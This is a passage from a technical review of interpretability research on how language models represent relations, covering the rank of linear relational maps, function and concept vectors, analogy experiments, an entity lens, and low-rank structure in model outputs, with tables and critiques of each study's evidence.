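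In an intervention, the researchers doubled the last separator's coordinates along the three components with the highest R². This changed the answer in 70% to 100% of trials for 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task, while equally large changes along the three components with the lowest R² changed it in at most 25%. For the remaining combination, Gemma on products and companies, the figures were 9% and 6%, respectively. Any change of answer counted, so the test shows that changes along three directions are enough to disrupt an answer, but it doesn't show whether three directions are enough to compute one. The regressions always used 30 components, so they don't show how few would be enough.

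### Function vectors

A function vector also represents a relation with one added vector, but it works differently from cold − hot. Researchers add it at the last token of a prompt, where it makes the model apply a relation to the query. The model's remaining layers still have to find the answer. The usual method has three steps:

1. Run the model on prompts with consistent examples, such as "hot" with "cold" and "big" with "small", and record the average output of every attention head.
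2. Run it on prompts with mismatched examples, such as "house" with "cold". Insert one head's recorded output at a time and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
3. Add up the recorded outputs of the heads with the largest effect.

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested whether these vectors stay the same when the prompt format changes. They used seven relations, including antonyms, translation and plurals, each in three formats: open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, and English multiple choice. The models were two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

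Function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from prompts of the same format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even though most pairs were for different relations. The prompt format therefore affects the vector more than the relation does.

The researchers then chose heads whose outputs were similar for the same relation in every format, and called the sum of their outputs a concept vector. These heads were almost entirely different from the ones chosen earlier. Across the four models, the top 20 heads of each kind had between zero and four in common.

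To compare the vectors, the team mixed antonym and English–French examples in one prompt and ended it with "salty". Without intervention, Llama 3.1 70B most often started the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. The table shows which token's probability rose most when they added each kind of antonym vector, and by how many percentage points.

| Format that supplied the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
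|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open-ended French | "su" (as in "sucré"), +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice | Opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

Across relations, function vectors had the larger effect when the formats matched, and concept vectors were more consistent when the formats differed. But concept vectors had almost no effect without examples of the relation in the prompt. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that function vectors start a task, while concept vectors can only strengthen one that is already present.

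When a relation's function vectors from two formats are perpendicular, they span two dimensions instead of one. More formats might add more dimensions, although the study doesn't measure this. A single vector for all formats would only select the computation, which could then use hundreds of dimensions in later layers, so it wouldn't make the relation one-dimensional.

### Encoding a relation and applying it

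A model can identify a relation and still fail to apply it. In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) studied this with prompts such as "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to". They kept only analogies for which the model knew both facts and removed those it could solve without the first pair.

Blocking attention from the last token to "Jane Austen" or "1984" in the middle and upper layers disrupted the answers, but blocking it to "Persuasion" had little effect. The state at "Jane Austen" therefore probably already contained what the model needed from the first pair. The relation could also be read from the states at "Jane Austen" and "1984" more often when the model answered correctly.

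The team then tried to fix wrong answers. They first replaced the opening pair with one from a correctly solved analogy about the same relation. If the answer was still wrong, they copied the hidden state of the pair's second entity to the word "as".

| Share of errors repaired | Llama-2-13B | Gemma-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a new first pair | 32.3% | 38.4% | 35.6% |
| By copying, among the remaining errors | 25.9% | 38.1% | 30.5% |
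| In total | 49.8% | 61.9% | 55.3% |

More than 60% of the errors remained even when the first pair had worked elsewhere, so applying a relation is often at least as hard as encoding it. The figures for copying are probably somewhat high, because Lee and colleagues report results for the best combination of source and target layers. The experiment also covered only three relations: authors, composers and official languages.

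If the relation's map has low rank but the model fails to apply the relation to the new entity, the model's accuracy on analogies will be low for a reason unrelated to rank.

### Aligning two sets of entities

Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, studied the third model. They trained a one-layer transformer on two sets of invented entities, with the same relations within each set. A special token, f, prompted the model to give an entity's counterpart in the other set. The model learned some counterparts from examples and had to infer the rest.

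The toy model first memorised the facts, then learned to combine two relations, and usually learned to infer counterparts last. By then, the two sets had similar arrangements in the embedding space, and the difference between an entity and its counterpart pointed roughly in the direction of the vector for f. The toy model thus combined two of the three models by aligning the sets and then adding a vector. With only 100 relation labels it never learned to infer counterparts, probably because so few labels make the entities' roles hard to tell apart. It almost never succeeded with a width of 64 dimensions, was more likely to succeed with 128 or 256, and became less likely to again with 512.

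The researchers then looked for the same alignment in Gemma2-2B, which has 26 layers. In the prompt, they linked entity 1 to entity 2 by relation a and to entity 3 by relation b, and linked entity 6 to entities 4 and 7 in the same way. They stated that 1 corresponds to 6 and asked for the counterpart of 3. The model gave the correct answer, 7, a probability of 74%. In a plot of the top two principal directions, the sets were only weakly aligned at layer 7 but clearly aligned at layer 21.

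The result depends heavily on the notation. With different symbols for the relations and the correspondence, the probability of 7 fell to 27%, and without markers around the entities it fell to 9%.

Minegishi and colleagues measured alignment with the Dirichlet energy, which here is the sum of squared distances between counterparts. This energy fell in the later layers as the probability of the correct answer rose. They found the same pattern in Llama, and in Gemma2-9B on 868 analogy questions in ordinary language.

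But low energy means only that counterparts are close together, which doesn't guarantee that one vector connects them. Suppose two entities are at (0, 0) and (1, 0), and their counterparts are at (0, 3) and (1, 3). Adding the vector (0, 3) maps each entity to its counterpart, and the energy is 18. If the counterparts are instead at (1, 0) and (0, 0), the energy is only 2, but adding the same vector to both entities can't map each to its counterpart. The measure also depends on the size of the hidden states, which can change between layers. The researchers describe much of their evidence as correlational and call for stronger interventions.

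The plot doesn't measure the number of dimensions either. Each set in the prompt has only three entities, and three points always lie in a plane, so the differences among them span at most two dimensions in any model.

Lee and colleagues measured alignment between short stories. Their score is the number of token pairs, one token from each story, that are each other's closest match, divided by the number of tokens in the shorter story. When a model correctly chose the analogous story over one with similar words, the analogous story also scored higher, especially in the middle layers. When the model chose wrongly, the story with similar words usually scored higher. This links alignment to correct answers but doesn't show that the model uses alignment to choose.

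### What the rank sweeps cover

Three of these studies vary a number of dimensions systematically, but none of them limits the map for a single relation.

| Study | What could have a limited dimension | Dimensions tested |
|---|---|---|
| Korchinski and colleagues | Word vectors from co-occurrence counts | Swept |
| Feucht and colleagues | A filter that all word pairs in a task share | Swept, with no loss down to 256 of 4,096 |
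| Lee and Vijayan | Principal components of hidden states | Fixed at 30 for the regressions |
| *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* | The average Jacobian of one relation | Full matrix only |
| Opiełka and colleagues | Function vectors and concept vectors | Number of heads varied, but not rank |
| Minegishi and colleagues | Hidden states of the toy model | Widths from 64 to 512, with a new model trained for each |

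The missing experiment could compare the first two models directly. Take the hidden states x and y of the two words in each pair from the same layer, as Feucht and colleagues do, and fit

y ≈ x + B A x + b,

where B A has rank r. At r = 0 this is a pure added vector. If accuracy on new pairs doesn't improve at higher ranks, the relation is additive at that layer. If it improves up to r = 5 and then levels off, five directions beyond the added vector are enough. In the small example, "opposite" would fail at r = 0 and succeed at r = 1.

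## What the retained dimensions show about encoding

If a map for "plays the instrument" works as well with ten directions as with all 4,096, there are at least four possible explanations. The model may apply a small operation specific to this relation. Earlier layers may already have added the answer to the subject's hidden state, so the map only reads it out. The relation may have so few different answers that ten directions can separate them. Or the model's outputs may have low rank on any text, factual or not.

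In a readout, the hidden state contains the answer before the prompt names the relation. For example, "trumpet" is already among the attributes stored at "Davis". An operation computes the answer instead. For the digits on a circle, rotating the vector for 4 by 108 degrees gives the vector for 7, though the vector for 4 doesn't contain a 7. The two are easy to confuse because copying a few numbers, as a readout does, is also a compact operation.

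| Explanation | Source of the low rank | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Relation-specific operation | The matrix that the model applies for this relation | Another relation's matrix gives the same answers |
| Readout | The few directions that hold this attribute in the subject's hidden state | The map works, but a method that ignores the relation can't find the answer in that state |
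| Few answers | The small number of different answers | A relation with hundreds of answers works on new subjects at a rank of about ten |
| Low-rank outputs | A general property of the model's predictions | Maps for arbitrary continuations of the same subjects need many more directions |

More than one explanation can be true of the same relation.

### The entity lens

Rohweder and colleagues tested the readout explanation by looking for the answer without using the relation. Their entity lens uses the neutral prompt "{} is known for", where the name of a person, country or other entity replaces the braces. They compute the Jacobian J_i of this prompt at several reference entities of the same type, then apply it to the hidden state s_e of a new entity e. The lens has two versions:

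noncontrastive: NEL(e) = mean of J_i s_e,

contrastive: CEL(e) = mean of J_i (s_e − s_i).

The decoder head turns the result into a score for every token. Neither version has a bias, so neither needs the scale factor β.

The contrastive version removes whatever the entity shares with the reference entities, which can include the answer. The token "French" had a median rank of 47 for 61 French speakers when the eight reference people were not French, and 665 when they were. In the noncontrastive version, the median rank stayed between 55 and 82. Chanin and colleagues' maps fitted to a single French city may have failed for a similar reason.

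To score a relation, the team gives the model the usual relation prompt, notes its answer, and finds the rank of that answer in the lens's output:

A = −median of log₁₀(rank).

A is −0.48 for the country a city is in, so the answer typically ranks about 3rd. It ranks about 7th for capitals, 5,100th for fathers and 31,000th for currencies.

The contrastive score has a rank correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness in OLMo-3-7B, over the 28 relations whose subjects are named entities. The lens uses one fixed layer, without examples of the relation or a list of answers. Rohweder and colleagues conclude that whether a linear map works depends largely on what the subject's hidden state already contains.

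Another experiment tested whether the lens reflects what the model tends to write about an entity. The model generated 90-token continuations of "{} is best known for" and a similar prompt. The correct answer appeared in 96% of cases for a city's country, 29% for a country's capital and 11% for a person's father. Across 14 relations, this rate correlated at 0.57 with how often the lens placed the correct answer in its top five.

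#### Controls for answers and token frequency

The team controlled for the average number of subjects that share an answer. This number has a correlation of 0.355 with faithfulness and 0.086 with the lens score. Removing its influence slightly raises the main correlation:

(0.7355 − 0.355 × 0.086) / √((1 − 0.355²)(1 − 0.086²)) ≈ 0.757.

Token frequency was estimated from the probability that the model gives each answer token after ten generic phrases. Controlling for token frequency gives 0.755, and controlling for both gives 0.784. Leaving out any one type of subject, such as people, gives values between 0.70 and 0.80.

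The number of distinct answers limits the rank, and it can differ greatly between relations with similar numbers of subjects per answer. Capitals and fathers both have about one subject per answer, but the data has 24 capitals and 968 fathers. In 14 relations, the published tables allow a rough control for the number of distinct answers, which correlates with faithfulness at about −0.7. The lens score correlates with faithfulness at about 0.8, or about 0.7 when the number of answers is held constant. The lens score therefore seems to measure something other than the number of answers, although 14 relations are a small sample.

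The correlation is weaker in the six other models the team tested, ranging from 0.43 in GPT-J to 0.69 in Gemma 2 9B. In GPT-J and Qwen3 8B, applying the decoder head directly to the subject's state predicted faithfulness better than the lens did. This also fits a readout, because the answer can then be decoded from the subject's state without any map.

The wording of the neutral prompt also affects the correlation. In Qwen3 8B, the prompt used for OLMo gave a correlation of 0.34. Adding a line break before the name raised it to 0.66, and putting "Entity:" before the name raised it to 0.73. The team tried these variants after seeing the low first result, so 0.73 may be somewhat too high.

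All these correlations are with faithfulness, so they show which relations a linear map can reproduce, but not how many directions the map needs. Truncating the lens and the relation's map at the same ranks would be a more direct test.

### Outliers and faults in the data

The lens predicts faithfulness poorly for relations with very few or very many answers. Rohweder and colleagues fitted a straight line to the 28 relations and measured each one's distance from it. Faithfulness was 29 percentage points above the line for a name's gender, 26 for a person's university and 24 for a landmark's continent. It was 38 points below the line for a person's father, 30 for a person's mother and 26 for a company's CEO.

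The team's explanation is that a map can choose between a few possible answers even if none is prominent in the subject's hidden state. Gender is an example, since few names are known mainly for their gender. When the relation is a person's father, the answer is different for each person, and the map almost always fails regardless of what the lens finds.

Name gender is a weak example, however, because its map is 53% faithful with only two possible answers, which is little better than guessing. Its position also depends on the scoring. The outlier analysis uses the rank of the exact answer token, while the main table accepts any word of the right gender, which gives a much better lens score. With that score, name gender would be more than 30 points below the line.

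The university relation has few answers only because of first-token scoring. The data lists 69 universities, and 29 of them start with "University". That word was also OLMo-3-7B's first token for 54 of the 91 people. In six of the 47 relations in the full data set, more than a quarter of the different answers share their first token with another answer. The share is 61% for mothers and 58% for fathers, so the map often only has to find a first name, but it still fails on both relations.

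Some subjects' names also lead the model to a different entity. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the lens's top token was "whistlebl", probably because a law firm called Thommessen is known for its work on whistleblowing. For the star "rho01 Cnc", the top tokens were about computer-controlled machining, which is also abbreviated CNC. Rohweder and colleagues call this reference competition. A map that fails on such a subject may be accurately decoding a representation of the wrong entity.

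These faults may explain why the lens does worse on individual facts. If the map reads out an answer already there, it should do best on the subjects whose answers the lens ranks highly. Within a relation, the two ranks have a correlation between −0.40 and 0.66, with a median of 0.24. The lowest values are for universities, occupations and instruments, where the team found reference competition. Until someone repeats the test on cleaner data, the correlation of 0.74 could partly reflect something that all facts in a relation share, such as the type of answer. It is also sensitive to single relations, since it was only 0.42 before the team corrected the scoring of presidents' birth and election years.

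### Swapping matrices between relations

If the model applied separate operations for capitals and largest cities, the matrix for one relation should not work for the other. Rohweder and colleagues tested this by combining the bias of one relation with the matrix of another. They used 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city and 24 athletes whose sport and position the maps had to identify. The table shows how many answers were correct for the relation that supplied the bias.

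| Relation that supplied the bias | Subjects | Own matrix | Matrix of the paired relation | Matrix from "{} is known for" | Bias alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 22 | 12 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Position in sport | 24 | 19 | 21 | 18 | 7 |
| Sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 21 | 6 |

The capital map was right as often with the largest-city matrix as with its own, and 11 of the 12 countries it got right were the same. The bias alone never gave a correct city, so the answer depends on both the matrix and the bias.

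Suppose the matrix adds 2 to the score of every city in the subject's country, and the bias for capitals adds 1 to every capital's score. For Canada, Ottawa then scores 3, Toronto 2, Canberra 1 and Sydney 0. If the bias instead favours each country's largest city, Toronto scores highest with the same matrix.

If real maps work this way, the rank of W shows how many directions are needed to find what is associated with a country, and much of the difference between "capital" and "largest city" is in the bias, which a rank sweep doesn't test. This would also support Christ and colleagues' property-extractor account, because a matrix that finds only cities in the right country could still produce the capital with the bias added.

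The matrices are not fully interchangeable. A matrix from a prompt about currencies preserved only 6 of the 12 correct capitals and 5 of the 12 largest cities, so the matrix probably also affects the type of answer. The test covers just two pairs of relations. The father and mother relations would be a better pair because they share 748 subjects and have the same type of answer, but neither map works well enough to test.

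The balance may also be different for linguistic relations. In the morphology study, the matrix alone gave the right answer about 90% of the time in GPT-J, so the bias can't be the main thing determining the answer. The entity lens doesn't cover these relations, because "teach is known for" is not a sensible prompt for finding "teacher". A relation-specific operation therefore remains plausible for the relations where linear maps work best.

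### A subject as a sum of its attributes

Ravfogel and colleagues developed a mathematical version of the readout explanation. They consider N subjects and R relations, each of which assigns every subject a different attribute at random. In their construction, a subject's vector is a sum of codes for its R attributes, with each code in its own block of coordinates. They prove that a one-layer transformer can store all N × R facts this way with

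d = 6R log(N) + 1

dimensions. The logarithm appears because the codes only have to be nearly perpendicular, and the number of dimensions needed for N such codes grows in proportion to log N.

A small network then selects the block for the relation in the prompt. One simple way to do this is to apply the function

max(0, x + g − 1)

to every coordinate x, where x is between 0 and 1, and g is 1 if the coordinate belongs to the requested relation and 0 otherwise. Suppose Miles Davis is (1, 0, 0, 1), where the first two coordinates encode the instrument and the last two the country. For a question about his instrument, the function gives (1, 0, 0, 0).

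The function is nonlinear because its effect depends on the relation. But for a fixed relation, g is constant and the function either keeps each coordinate or sets it to zero, so it is a linear map from subject to answer whose rank is the size of one block. The theory therefore explains why a single matrix can represent a relation and why that matrix has low rank. It also predicts that the rank grows slowly with the number of answers. A relation with 1,000 answers needs about three times as many dimensions as one with ten.

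#### Tests in a one-layer transformer

The team trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations. When the subjects' vectors were trained, 128 dimensions were enough to memorise every fact. When the vectors were fixed at random values, 16 relations required 512 dimensions. The number of dimensions needed grew with the logarithm of N for trained vectors and much faster for fixed ones.

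Linear maps recovered nearly all attributes from the trained vectors, including those of subjects not used to fit the maps. The maps did no better than chance on the fixed vectors.

The researchers then tested whether the small network had learned to select attributes or had stored the facts itself. They froze the trained model, invented a new set of random facts, and used the linear maps to compute subject vectors encoding them. The model answered a substantial share of questions about the new facts correctly. Old facts stored in its other weights could not have supplied these answers.

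The errors of models that were too small also fit the theory. In models with 24 to 48 dimensions and 16 relations, 78% to 84% of errors were attributes of the right subject but for the wrong relation, compared with 0.37% expected by chance.

Each relation in these experiments has 4,096 different answers, one for every subject, much like the "person father" relation. A large number of answers therefore doesn't prevent a linear encoding. But the training repeated each fact until the model had memorised it, and ordinary training text probably doesn't name most people's fathers often enough for that.

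The evidence about rank is less clear. Ravfogel and colleagues edited one attribute at a time by inverting the linear maps. They got the most precise edits when they truncated the inverse to about the smallest number of dimensions that can store all the facts, and they regard this as consistent with the theory. But that number covers all R relations, while each relation's block in the construction is only about 1/R that size, so the result doesn't show that training gives each relation its own small block. As in other inverse sweeps, the best rank may also depend on noise.

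#### Probes in large models

The same study trained linear probes on five large models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B. Each probe maps the hidden state at a subject's name to the decoder head's vector for the first token of the answer. On facts from the T-REx data set that three of the models knew, the correct token ranked first for 53% to 55% of new subjects. Always guessing the most common answer would have been correct for 14% to 18%.

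For a different set of facts about people, the mean reciprocal rank (the average of one divided by the correct token's rank) rose from 0.44 in the raw embedding to 0.69 at the best layer. This is consistent with enrichment, since the layers in between could have added attributes to the name.

The probes had a fixed rank of 512, so they don't show how few dimensions would be enough. They show only that the answers are present in linear form. Ravfogel and colleagues have not tested whether large models select an attribute with a small network, as their toy model does.

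### Training frequency

How often a subject and its answer appear together in the training text may determine which answers become part of the subject's hidden state. Merullo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between this frequency and the causality of a relation's linear map. Good maps consistently appeared for relations whose subjects and answers occurred together at least about 1,100 times in GPT-J's training data, 2,000 times in OLMo-7B's and 4,400 times in OLMo-1B's.

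We would expect this from a readout if repetition adds "Paris" to the hidden state for "France". But a relation-specific operation might also need many examples before the model learns it. Rare subjects could distinguish the two, because an operation learned from common countries should also work for rare ones, while a readout requires the model to have stored each fact. The capital map did worse on less common countries, although the model knew all the answers. This favours a readout, but the numbers are small, and the hidden states for rare countries may also be less suitable as inputs to an operation.

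Frequency was a weaker predictor in OLMo-3-7B. Rohweder and colleagues counted the training documents that mention each subject and answer. Faithfulness had a correlation of 0.46 with the number of documents that mention both, 0.57 with the number that mention the answer at all, and 0.14 with the number that mention the subject. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Merullo's team measured causality and used a different set of relations.

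The correlation of 0.57 is compatible with the control for token frequency, which found no link with faithfulness. That control used the probability of the answer's first token after generic phrases, and a common first token such as "New" can belong to an answer that few documents mention.

### Signals spread over attention heads

A relation-specific operation might depend on only a few attention heads. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, studied which heads carry information about the relation. They trained linear probes to classify the relation between two entities in a text, using what each head adds to the hidden state just before the second entity:

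contribution of head h = W_h × Σ_j a_j v_j,

where v_j is the vector the head reads from token j, a_j is the attention it pays to that token, and W_h is its output matrix.

With 16 relations and five training examples of each, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B reached an average F1 score of 0.72. The score was 0.99 for the constellation a star belongs to and 0.40 for "part of". Precision was lower for relations that have many different objects in Wikidata and for relations whose entities are usually linked in several other ways. It was also lower when the probe's evidence came from many heads.

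Popovič and Färber measured this spread as the number of heads needed to account for 95% of the total contribution to the probe's decision. They stress that this number describes the probe and may not show how the model finds the answer, so a wide spread is only weak evidence against a compact operation. The spread could still matter for rank, because each head can pass on only a limited number of directions, and a relation that uses many heads can therefore have a map of higher rank. The study did not measure whether this happens.

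The constellation result shows that recognising a relation is different from finding its answer. The probe recognised this relation almost perfectly, but the Jacobian map matched the model's answer for fewer than half of the stars in both GPT-J and OLMo-3-7B.

In an easier test with five relations, where chance accuracy is 20%, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B was right 91% of the time when it used everything the heads contributed, and 65% of the time when it used only what they took from the subject's last token. Much of the information about the relation therefore comes from other tokens, which fits the theory that the subject supplies the attributes and the rest of the prompt selects one.

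### Low rank in the model's outputs

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, found approximately low-rank structure in models' predictions for ordinary text. They arranged the predictions in a large matrix. Each row is an opening text h, and each column combines a continuation c with a possible next token z. The entry is

L(h; c, z) = log p(z | h, c) − average over z′ of log p(z′ | h, c),

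where the average runs over the whole vocabulary. For example, the row "Miles Davis" and the column for "plays the" followed by "trumpet" give the score of "trumpet" in the usual prompt.

If the continuation is empty, the decoder head limits the matrix's rank to roughly the length of the hidden state. This limit doesn't apply to longer continuations, because the model processes h and c together through many nonlinear layers. A low-rank matrix still approximated the scores well. This structure was much weaker in an untrained OLMo-1b, so it doesn't come from the architecture alone.

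The singular values in OLMo-7b follow a power law,

σ_i ≈ C × i^(−α), with α ≈ 0.54.

When α is above 0.5, the sum of the squared singular values stays finite however large the matrix becomes, so a fixed rank is enough for any chosen accuracy. When α is below 0.5, the required rank grows with the matrix. The untrained model had an α of about 0.37.

A fixed rank can still be very large. In a matrix with 10,000 singular values that follow this law, the largest 500 account for only about three-quarters of the sum of squares. If the law continued indefinitely, reaching 90% would take more than ten trillion directions. The probabilities can be close to correct at a much lower rank, because small errors in the scores often barely change them. But the singular values alone don't show that the model's outputs as a whole fit into a few hundred dimensions.

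The approximation can be used to generate text. Golowich and colleagues wrote the row for one prompt as a weighted sum of the rows for other prompts, then used the same weights to combine the model's next-token scores for those other prompts. This gave coherent continuations of the original prompt. The text still reflected the original prompt when the other prompts were made of shuffled tokens.

#### Whether this explains the relation maps

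If the whole matrix had rank d, every opening text h would have a vector φ(h) of d numbers, and every column a vector ψ, such that

L(h; c, z) = φ(h) · ψ(c, z).

If the rows are musicians' names and the continuation is "plays the", the score of each instrument is a linear function of the subject vector φ(h). The same is true of "was born in" and every other continuation, so every relation would have a linear map from the same vectors, without any mechanism specific to relations.

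This doesn't fully explain the measured maps. They take the hidden state at "Davis" as input, and φ("Miles Davis") may not be a linear function of that state. A limit that applies to all outputs also can't explain why a map works for capitals but fails for CEOs. And because the approximation is measured on ordinary text, it could be accurate on average but inaccurate for a particular relation.

A direct test would pair the same subjects with continuations that prompt for a relation and with arbitrary ones, such as "and then the". If both sets need about the same number of directions, the low rank has little to do with relations. This might be the case, since many of the linear relationships between the opening texts remained when Golowich and colleagues shuffled the tokens of the continuations.

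### Relations without a linear map

A model can correctly complete facts about a relation that has no good linear map. GPT-J, for example, correctly names the CEOs of some companies. Merullo and colleagues report an accuracy of 84% but a causality of only 44% for the relation between a star and its constellation, and a similar gap for the relation between a product and the company that makes it. Hernandez and colleagues conclude that models can use very different methods to store and retrieve facts that seem similar.

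If the model applies a compact operation for each relation, these cases mean that the operation is not always linear, though it could still use few dimensions. For example, suppose four companies have the hidden states (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the first two share one CEO while the other two share another. No linear map can give the correct answer for all four, although the two dimensions contain enough information to identify the CEO of each company.

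If a map is treated as a readout, its failure could mean that the model adds the answer later, retrieves it at another token, or encodes it nonlinearly. The estimate could also be wrong, since Valer and colleagues found linear information that Jacobian maps missed. The strongest evidence against a readout would be if probes trained on many subjects failed at every layer for a relation that the model answers correctly. The probes of Ravfogel and colleagues could test this for CEOs, because they don't need a separate weight vector for every answer. At the best layer, these probes had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.58 for facts about companies, but this is an average over several relations.

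The number of answers can't explain all the failures. Currencies and capitals have almost the same number of different answers in the data, but the map works much better for capitals. The number of answers doesn't determine the measured rank either. In GPT-J, the search for the best edits chose rank 68 for capitals, although 23 directions are enough to separate 24 answers.

If the low rank of all a model's outputs explained the linear maps, the relation between companies and their CEOs should have a linear map too, at least from φ(h). The failure to find one counts against this explanation, unless φ(h) differs substantially from the hidden state or the low-rank approximation is poor for CEOs. Measuring the approximation's error on prompts about CEOs would distinguish between these two possibilities.

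A map that fails at every rank has no meaningful rank, so the published ranks come mainly from relations that are close to linear. The number of dimensions the other relations use is unknown.
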